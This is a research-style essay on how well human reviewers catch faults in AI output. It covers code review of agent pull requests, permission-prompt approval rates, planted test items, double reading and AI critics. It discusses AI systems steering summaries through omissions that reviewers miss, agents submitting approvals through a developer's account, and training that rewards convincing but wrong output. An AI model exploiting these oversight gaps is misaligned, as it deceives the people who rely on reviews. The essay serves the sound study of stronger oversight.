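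*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the agent-written pull requests that developers merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to near the 14% typical of human-written requests. But for 40.1% of agent-written requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. She has usually asked for the change and wants it finished, so she is closer to a user than a reviewer.

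*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects in AI research and development. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for requests with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among the people who submitted the most requests, the review rate fell below 30%.

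Kraishan also counted how often developers reversed a merged change within 90 days. They reversed 6.1% of Codex's changes, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by Devin, another agent. Codex, the agent with the fewest review records, also had the lowest reversal rate, perhaps because people gave it easier jobs. But developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem. If an agent steers projects toward one company's paid storage service by choosing it whenever a program needs to store data, the code still works, so nobody has a reason to reverse it. Researchers can use workplace logs to measure how much effort people put into reviewing and which failures they later found, but they can't calculate the share of steered changes that reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many got through.

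### Rising volume and easier approvals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI came to write about 90% of its pull requests. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. AI-written requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other requests of similar size by the same authors in the same month.

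A pull request that waits longer isn't necessarily read more closely, because it can sit untouched in a queue. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' requests merged faster on average than people's, yet those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Reviewers complain more about what they have to read than about speed. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% said low-effort AI-generated requests from newcomers were a problem, and 25.9% called them a major problem.

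Individual reviewers also seem to approve agent-written requests more often as they gain experience with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed agent-written requests at least ten times in 2025. Approvals made up 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last, while the median time from a request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Approvals of human-written requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

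Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust does. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust good code would still inspect it as closely. This argument is weak because reviewers often comment when they find a problem, so better code would lead to fewer comments as well as more approvals. The agents' makers updated them during 2025, and the study didn't measure whether the code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, found the same rise in approvals but no decline in how varied, specific or practical the comments were. People wrote fewer comments, but those comments seem to have been as good as before.

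Agarwal and colleagues see these results as contradicting their own finding that review of agents' code has become more common. Both findings could be right, since a project might review more of its requests while each reviewer became more willing to approve them. To tell whether reviewers were approving out of habit or justified trust, someone would have to reread a sample of the changes each reviewer approved early and late, and count the defects that got through.

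### Approvals that no person may have made

A logged approval may not mean that a person was involved. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London startup with three engineers, including Manji, where every change to the main code needed approval from someone other than its author. Over two weeks in October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code, apart from those by an automated updating tool, met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent. He did not record which were which, and the two kinds of approval look identical on GitHub.

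The other two engineers described what their own approvals involved. One had agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. This engineer also approved two requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no category for a conditional approval, and both requests went into the main code without the fix.

Both engineers said that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the official check. Reading the change on its own, or confirming what the automatic checks had already shown, added little. Two people's accounts can only illustrate the point, but they fit the lamp summary, whose fault a reviewer can find only by opening the bids.

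### Permission prompts

Coding agents also delete files, install programs and send data, and these actions may leave no trace in the finished code. Many agents therefore ask the user's permission before acting. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied code review and permission prompts separately, so little is known about whether people who read an agent's code carefully are also careful about what they let it do.

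Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The true level of acceptance is higher, because many users switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them altogether.

Careless users would approve most prompts, but so would careful users with a good agent. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user who rejects all ten, along with 20 harmless ones that she doesn't want, approves 97%. A careless user who rejects 3% of prompts at random also approves 97%, but stops a dangerous one only about once in 3,300 prompts. Telling these users apart would require a record of which prompts were dangerous. It would also help to know how long users spent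 on each prompt and whether they looked up what a command did.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a job, so they are willing to object. However, users often reject a plan to get a better one, and they do so while they are thinking about what they want. Its stronger evidence comes from 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in a practice environment without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, not much above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject.

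This is the rate at which testers caught planted items, and it is very low given that the commands were obviously dangerous. But testers had no files of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Still, the 97% could reflect careful reading only if real users were several times better than the testers at noticing danger, and Anthropic has published no evidence that they are.

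People may approve without reading for reasons other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. The approval prompt may also contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions had gone ahead on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for instance, shows the script's name but not its commands, so even a user who reads it carefully can't tell what the script will do.

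### From approving to interrupting

With experience, people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

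Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These problems get in the way of what a user wants, so she notices them. An agent that finishes the job smoothly while serving someone else's goals gives her no such reason to step in. The figures also compare different people, and those who reach 750 sessions may already have been more trusting, or more attentive, when they started.

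Someone who lets the agent run and intervenes when something looks wrong has also switched from judging one item at a time to monitoring a machine that nearly always works, often while doing something else. In the cockpit experiments, people missed most of the failures under these conditions.

### Invented citations and a flood of papers

Checking a page for slant is slow, but even errors that take only a minute to check can get through. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer drafted a court filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented, and the colleague who signed it did not look them up. The opposing lawyers, who had an interest in finding faults, tried to find the decisions and couldn't. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the person responsible for a document may skip even a quick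 check.

Scientific conferences also have to handle a large volume of submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 in both 2025 and 2026. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and the committee feared it could no longer discuss submissions properly. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had already gone from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

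For 2027, STOC limits each author to five submissions and requires authors to give their names and make their papers public. In its *Call for Papers*, STOC also asks for a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use, and reviewers remain responsible for their verdicts.

The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without the new rules. Even with the rules, STOC's public list has 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 for a committee of the same size in the previous two years. Outside reviewers take on part of this work. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours.

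The committee calls the rules an experiment and has not yet reported results. The video requirement is the most interesting one for AI review in general, because it moves some of the work from reviewers to the people who submit. An author who has to explain a proof for 20 minutes has a strong reason to understand it first. Similarly, an officer who had to present and defend the lamp summary to the committee might open the bids. But an officer who knew the bids only from the AI's summary could still explain it fluently and pass on its slant.

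### Whether overseeing wears down the skill it needs

The records so far concern effort and attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents also gradually makes people less able to oversee them. Agents produce more plans, actions and explanations than a person can follow, so users fall back on shortcuts such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent rarely needs help, they stop keeping track of its actions. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill they would need to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the better the machine, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

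Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train on it. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce more output like that. This last step is speculative for agents used at work, though the experiments with paid evaluators described earlier showed that training can make wrong answers more convincing.

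The evidence on lost skill is too limited to support the argument. The most relevant evidence comes from the before-and-after colonoscopy study described earlier, in which doctors working without AI found fewer adenomas after their clinics adopted it than before. But those doctors were examining patients, not reviewing an AI's finished work. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this is weak evidence that they had become worse at spotting errors.

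The workplace records give only mixed support to the idea that reviewers lose their skill. Claude Code's testers got much worse within a single session, which is too fast for a loss of skill and looks more like habit or fatigue. The 400 code reviewers commented less over the months, but the quality of their comments did not decline, which would be surprising if they were losing their understanding of code. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often, so at least some of them were still following what it did. But none of these groups stopped programming completely, and losing the skill may take years.

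Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is still working. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule it out. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but point out that a tired user may not read them and that a confident explanation can increase misplaced trust.

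A direct test would measure how well reviewers find faults without AI when they start the job and again a year later, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand. It should measure newcomers separately, because someone who has never read a full set of bids may not know what a summary should mention.

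## Trials of changes to the reviewer's routine

An organisation can change how its reviewers work without changing what they read. It can give them breaks, feedback or bonuses, mix test items into their work, or have a second person read each page. It can also ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's, or hold them accountable for their decisions. Most trials of these changes involved people looking for letters, weapons or tumours. Greater alertness should help reviewers catch accidental errors that are visible on the page, but it will help them catch steering only if they look where the evidence is.

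### Breaks, feedback and rewards

In Buser's hour-long test, screeners who took breaks reported less distress but did no better at detection. Screeners who later worked longer sessions at an airport said that continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes on average, and that about 32 minutes was ideal. If an agency's reviewers spend three minutes on a page, the airport schedule of a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes would add a minute and a half per page, unless they did other useful work during the breaks. Staff comfort may justify the added time, but the trial gives no reason to expect that reviewers would catch more steered outputs.

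Feedback might help people notice that their performance is slipping. Robison and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In one, 595 students watched characters flash past for nine minutes and pressed a key when they saw a zero. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks, and about half saw their score for the block during the pause. The students' ability to tell zeros from other characters (d′) fell by 0.17 per block without scores and by 0.03 with them. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, feedback again reduced the decline but did not remove it.

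The last experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from feedback. These students did better on reasoning tests, which may explain the result. When the researchers combined data from two of the experiments, feedback helped most among people with low reasoning scores. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the setting had changed along with the students, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, feedback may do little for capable professionals.

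Showing reviewers their scores takes seconds, but scoring them requires knowing the right answers. If the national agency gave feedback only on flags that it had followed up, reviewers at the most lenient setting would hear about 100 false alarms and 1.2 catches a day, and never about their misses. That could make them less willing to flag, as feedback did in the blood-cell experiment. In a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues cite, feedback that exaggerated misses made people flag too readily. Feedback therefore needs to include misses, which in practice means planting items whose answers are known.

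Showing people where they have already looked seems to be less useful. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports essentially no benefit across six experiments, and the one exception disappeared when that experiment was repeated almost exactly.

*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of putting $18 at risk to keep participants attentive. Participants watched photographs that changed every 0.8 seconds and pressed a key for cities but not for the occasional mountain. In one version, each wrong press cost 25 cents. In the other, participants lost the whole $18 if they pressed the key for a single marked mountain, which could appear at any time.

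With small losses, d′ fell by about 0.08 a minute over ten minutes. With the single large loss, it fell by only 0.01 a minute among people who had already done the small-loss version. Among people who started with the large loss, d′ declined as usual in one group but showed no significant decline in another. Each group had only about 18 people. Participants performed better overall with either kind of reward than unpaid participants did in an earlier study.

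An agency could copy the large stake by making a bonus depend on one planted page that might turn up at any time. If reviewers were penalized only for misses, their safest strategy would be to flag everything, so the bonus would also need a penalty for false alarms. Esterman and colleagues guarded against a similar strategy by also taking the $18 if someone failed to press for the city just before the marked mountain.

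None of these changes gives a reviewer new evidence. A bonus might persuade her to open the bids, but these experiments could not test that because everything participants needed was on the screen.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many airports plant test items with a system called *threat image projection*. It merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a fake. If it was, she examines the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system also records how many fakes each screener catches, and European rules require extra training for those who score too low.

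Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. In the earlier years, about 100 fakes per screener were enough for a rough comparison. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory training, they recommend a higher standard, which required 214 fakes per screener on average. If the national agency planted 40 steered summaries a day among its 13 reviewers, each reviewer would need about seven weeks of work to see 100.

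These scores help predict which screeners will catch real items that testers try to smuggle through. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, compared with around 90% of the fakes by the later years. The system also provides no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid.

Some fakes are probably too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. They judged 65% of the images with loose items in a tray to be unrealistic in some way, compared with 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. For example, they described a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. People who write slanted summaries as tests could make the same mistake. If they use slants they are sure count as steering,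 those may be easier to spot than slants designed to go unnoticed.

Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only encounter fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. Reviewers who have only caught planted steering might likewise dismiss a real case as another test.

### Whether planted items raise detection

Planted items make targets seem more common, which should counteract the prevalence effect. The evidence from airports is thin. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which airports that had adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that had not. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is secret.

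Becker and colleagues' own experiments give clearer results. In one, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in 10% of the real displays. Adding 50 planted displays to 150 real ones raised the hit rate on the real displays from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 2%. For the target that appeared in 80% of the planted displays, the hit rate on real displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other target, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, the hit rate did not rise for a target that the researchers never planted.

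Eye tracking showed that when items were planted, people looked first at shapes that resembled the commonly planted target, which may explain this result. An agency that planted summaries with missing penalties would probably teach its reviewers to look for missing penalties, but they might be no better at noticing that a summary had left out a supplier's refund guarantee.

The gain may also come with more false alarms when targets are hard to recognise. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared planted items with double reading at the same workload. Each image had either two initial readers, or one who used the time saved to read planted images. The planted images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. When the targets were blurred discs that imitated tumours, adding planted images probably raised the hit rate, but it almost tripled the false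 alarm rate, to about 20%. Readers were about equally good at telling images with targets from those without under both methods.

The participants were not radiologists, and an agency would plant far fewer items. Still, a subtle slant is more like a blurred disc than a clear letter, so planting items may make reviewers more willing to flag steering without making them better at recognising it. That could be worthwhile where a miss would be very harmful, but the agency would need to plan for the extra flags.

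Forty planted pages a day would add two hours to the agency's 100 hours of reading. Someone would also have to write convincing slanted summaries and make sure none reached a committee.

### Estimating the faults that remain

Planted items can also help estimate how many real faults reviewers have missed. Suppose an agency plants 20 steered summaries in a month's work. Its reviewers catch eight of them, or 40%, along with six real cases that the agency confirms. If real steering is as easy to catch as the planted kind, those six are about 40% of all the real cases. That means there were about 15 real cases, and reviewers missed about nine.

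The estimate is rough even if that assumption holds. Catching eight of 20 is consistent with a true hit rate from about 22% to 61%, so the number missed could be between four and 21. Chance variation in the number of real cases caught widens the range further.

A month with no real catches would give an estimate of zero real cases, which is too reassuring. If there were three real cases and the hit rate was 40%, reviewers would miss all three about 22% of the time.

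Planted items that are too easy cause a larger problem, because they overstate how much real steering reviewers catch. If reviewers catch only 20% of it, the six confirmed cases imply 30 in total, and 24 got through instead of nine. In the airport figures, screeners catch 90% of fakes, so a manager who assumed they did as well with real threats would expect them to miss 10%. They missed about twice that share in the smuggling tests.

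Rereading the same pages may not reveal this mistake. *Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets more or less at random but tend to miss the same faint targets each time. If the nine summaries were missed by chance, a second reading at the same hit rate should find three or four of them. If all nine can be caught only with facts missing from the page, a second reading may find none, and the agency could wrongly conclude that little steering remains. A better check is to compare a random sample of approved summaries with the bids.

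### Double reading and arbitration

A second reader may notice what the first missed. The largest body of evidence comes from breast screening in England, where two readers review each case and a further review, called *arbitration*, settles their disagreements. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) examined a year of records covering 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them for more tests. At least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, and arbitration reduced this to 4.08%. The second reader alone flagged 627 of the 7,055 cancers found (8.9%).

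Double reading with arbitration therefore found more cancers than the first reader alone while recalling fewer women. But 8.9% is a modest contribution. If two readers each caught 70% of cancers, as the Boston radiologists did in the clinic, and their misses were independent, about 23% of the cancers found would come from the second reader alone. The English readers must each have caught a much larger share, or often missed the same cancers. Arbitrators may also have dismissed some cancers that only the second reader had flagged.

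Some English breast screening centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper and colleagues, 2022) compared this practice with independent reading, using records of about 1.1 million women from the CO-OPS trial. Second readers were more likely to recall a woman if they could see that the first reader had done so. When they could not see the decision, the odds that a woman would be recalled were about 8% lower, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found, so independent reading seems to have avoided some false alarms. The researchers did not randomly assign centres to either practice, so other differences between them may have contributed.

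Laboratory evidence on whether double reading reduces misses is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment in which pairs of people missed fewer targets on simulated mammograms, but Becker and colleagues cite another in which a second searcher did not reduce the prevalence effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also describes an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type. Reviewers could divide the work similarly, with one checking the figures and the other looking for omissions.

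Arbitration could reduce the number of steered summaries caught, because individual reviewers miss most of them. Suppose three of the agency's reviewers each catch 33% of steered pages and work independently. Two of them read every page, and the third reads only the pages they disagree on and decides whether to flag them. A flag needs two votes, so the group catches only about 25% of steered pages, fewer than one reviewer would alone. False alarms fall from about 20 a day to less than one.

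If the arbitrator opened the bids and always recognised the slant, the group would catch 55%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the arbitrator would have about 40 disagreements a day to settle, which would take 20 hours at half an hour each. The second reading would add another 100 hours. An agency that adopted double reading would need to choose its arbitration rule carefully, since the wrong one could cancel the benefit of the second reader.

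### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who form their own view first have something to compare with the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 participants. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people follow wrong suggestions less often than designs that showed the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

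In a later experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found that participants agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, if they recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's. These participants also considered its advice less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This suggests that judging first may make reviewers more independent of the AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes, so they might reject more steered summaries but also more sound ones.

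Reading the bids first and noting each supplier's main weaknesses addresses omissions more directly than breaks or bonuses do, because the officer would then expect to see Norgate's penalties in the summary. But reading 180 pages takes hours and removes most of the reason for having a summary.

She could instead write down a few questions before reading the summary, such as whether any supplier had paid penalties or lost a contract, and look up the answers in the bids. Neither experiment tested this shorter version. It would also miss any important fact she had not thought to ask about.

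Users' dislike matters because people can evade a rule they resent. A reviewer could type a hasty first judgement just to reveal the AI's answer, and the record would still show she had followed the procedure. Planted items would help an agency detect this.

### Accountability and working in pairs

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions on a simulated flight task. These students made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable.

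In the simulated flights described earlier, however, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may only be because careful pilots also feel more responsible. If so, an announcement from management that people are accountable would not have the same effect.

Reviewers' responsibilities probably matter as well. If reviewers are responsible for factual accuracy, they will look up Norgate's repair time and approve the page. If they must confirm that a summary omits nothing that could change the decision, they have a reason to open the bids.

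Accountability can also discourage people from rejecting the machine's advice, as legal worries did for two radiologists in the aneurysm study. An organisation would need to hold reviewers accountable for approving bad summaries as well as for rejecting good ones.

Pairing people is not a substitute, since adding a busy co-pilot did not significantly reduce errors in Skitka's student crews. Double reading in breast screening gives the second person a more definite job, which is to examine every image and record a verdict. An organisation that only asks two people to monitor the same AI system is closer to the student crews.

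### Evidence and cost

The table ranks the changes by how strong the evidence is that they raise detection. The time estimates assume three minutes a page. The last column covers omissions like those in the lamp summary.

| Change | Evidence of better detection | Added cost per page | Likely help with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | Strongest, from records of routine screening | 3 minutes, plus arbitration | Little unless someone opens the bids |
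| Planted items | Moderate, mainly from laboratory experiments | 4 seconds if 2% of pages are planted, plus writing them | Mainly for the kinds planted |
| Judging first | Limited, but from tests with wrong AI advice | Minutes for a few questions, hours for full bids | Good if the reviewer uses the bids |
| Accountability | Mixed, positive for students but not for pilots | Little, plus any extra checking | Some if it covers omissions |
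| Periodic feedback | Mixed, positive in two of three experiments | A few seconds, plus planted items | Little by itself |
| Rewards | Weak, from short tasks with small groups | Money, but no reading time | Little unless they lead to more checking |
| Breaks | No benefit in the best trial | 1.5 minutes on the airport schedule | None expected |

The order is very different when the changes are ranked by cost. Accountability, feedback, rewards and planted items cost little per page, though planted items take work to prepare. Breaks cost more, double reading costs more still, and a full reading of the bids costs the most.

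A second reading takes 100 hours a day, which the agency could instead spend comparing 200 approved summaries with their bids. If it chose the summaries at random, and its first reviewers had caught 33% of steered pages, the comparisons would reveal at most about 0.13 more steered summaries a day. A second reader would catch 0.44 more a day if her misses were independent of the first reader's, or 0.22 more if half of all steering were invisible to both. So the second reader may be the better choice if some of the steering is visible on the page.

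If all the steering is by omissions that can be detected only by checking the bids, a second reader of the summaries would find nothing, while the 200 comparisons would reveal about one steered summary every five days. The agency could make the comparisons more useful by choosing the largest contracts, where a hidden slant would do the most damage.

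## Trials of machine help for reviewers

Software can help a reviewer by choosing which outputs she reads, telling her what may be wrong with them, or making them easier to check. For example, it could send her the lamp summary because it looks unusual, warn her that it omits Norgate's late-repair penalties, or show her the relevant pages of the bids. Unlike breaks and bonuses, the warning and the pages would give her evidence from outside the summary. But the software can also be wrong, possibly about the same things as the system that wrote the summary.

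### Choosing what people read

The largest trial of machine help is MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, in which radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support and did 44% less reading. In the trial, described by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, software gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists were told to reveal these marks only after reading the images. Women in the comparison group had standard double reading without AI.

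The extra cancers came with almost no extra false alarms, 772 among about 53,000 women with AI support and 765 among about as many without it. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was not substantially worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. These rates imply that d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, so the readers did not just become more willing to flag mammograms.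 Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours.

MASAI tested the sorting and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The scores may also have helped by counteracting the prevalence effect. Radiologists could see the scores from the start, and Hernström and colleagues hoped that high scores would make them more inclined to flag a case and low scores less inclined. The radiologists did not simply obey the software. Their instructions were to recall women in its highest-risk 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

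Similar sorting would be very valuable to the national agency if it worked as well for text. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, ran the software version used in MASAI on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The 10% of examinations with the highest scores contained 78% of the cancers. If a program could rank bid summaries equally well, the top 200 each day would contain, on average, about 1.6 of the two steered summaries, compared with 0.2 in a random sample of 200. Reviewers could compare all 200 with the bids in the 100 hours they now spend reading 2,000 pages.

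Ranking works less well when steering looks unlike past cases, because the software has to learn from examples that someone has already recognised. Larsen and colleagues also tested a newer version of the software. It gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists had not found. Some of these cancers may have been impossible to rank correctly. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 119 Swiss cases, and radiologists could see no sign of cancer in 68.9% of the earlier images even in retrospect. An omission likewise leaves no sign on the page, though a program that also read the bids could find it.

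Steering has far fewer confirmed examples than cancer, and people disagree about them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had two researchers label manipulation in 100 chatbot replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. An AI classifier's agreement with them ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, which would make it nearly useless for ranking.

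Sorting also leads reviewers to check fewer of the pages that the software ranks low. If the ranking program can't distinguish a new kind of steering from ordinary text, only about a tenth of the steered pages will be in the top tenth, and nobody will read the rest. The agency would need to keep reviewing a random sample of low-ranked pages to have any chance of noticing steering among them.

Outputs could also be sorted by an AI system's confidence in its own judgments. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI rater that used a search engine to judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. It was right about 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people's votes replaced the AI's judgments on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. But the published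 figures imply that about 125 of the AI rater's 236 errors were in sentences it was confident about, which no person would have read under this arrangement.

### Telling reviewers what may be wrong

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment with AI critics, came unusually close to testing whether people can detect steered output. People wrote summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Some summaries were honest, and others had a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Other people then listed every fault they could find, either alone or with up to eight criticisms from an AI model on the screen.

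People found the deliberate flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the AI's criticisms, and took about as long either way. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the criticisms written without AI help to be valid, and 71% of those written with it. Because people wrote more criticisms when they had help, valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

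Most of the AI's criticisms were about omissions from the summaries, which is promising for cases like the lamp summary. The AI could compare each summary with its source, a passage a few pages long. A set of bids is much longer, though today's models can handle far more text than those of 2022. The participants were also told to find faults, and this difference is harder to allow for. An ordinary reviewer has to decide whether to approve a page, and she may dismiss a criticism that would delay her.

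OpenAI then trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written programs and checked that an AI critic sometimes missed them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, took about 50 minutes to review each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

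CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Contractors who edited its comments wrote more complete reviews than unaided contractors, with fewer invented bugs than in CriticGPT's own reviews. When the researchers made CriticGPT write longer lists, it caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, much like a reviewer changing their criterion for reporting a bug. Contractors working with CriticGPT balanced the two better than it did alone at any list length, so they contributed some ability to tell real bugs from false ones.

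However, the reviewers contributed mostly by deleting bad comments and less often by adding new ones, so they would probably not catch a bug that the critic missed. The programs were also short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test faults spread across many lines.

AI critics have since become much better at finding known types of error. In the October 2026 test on medical papers described earlier, every AI model found far more of the planted errors than human referees had. How people use a critic's findings may now matter more than whether it can produce them.

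### Two opponents or one adviser

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope each system will expose the other's false claims and omissions. They often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI adviser argues for a single answer. They usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it is right only half the time.

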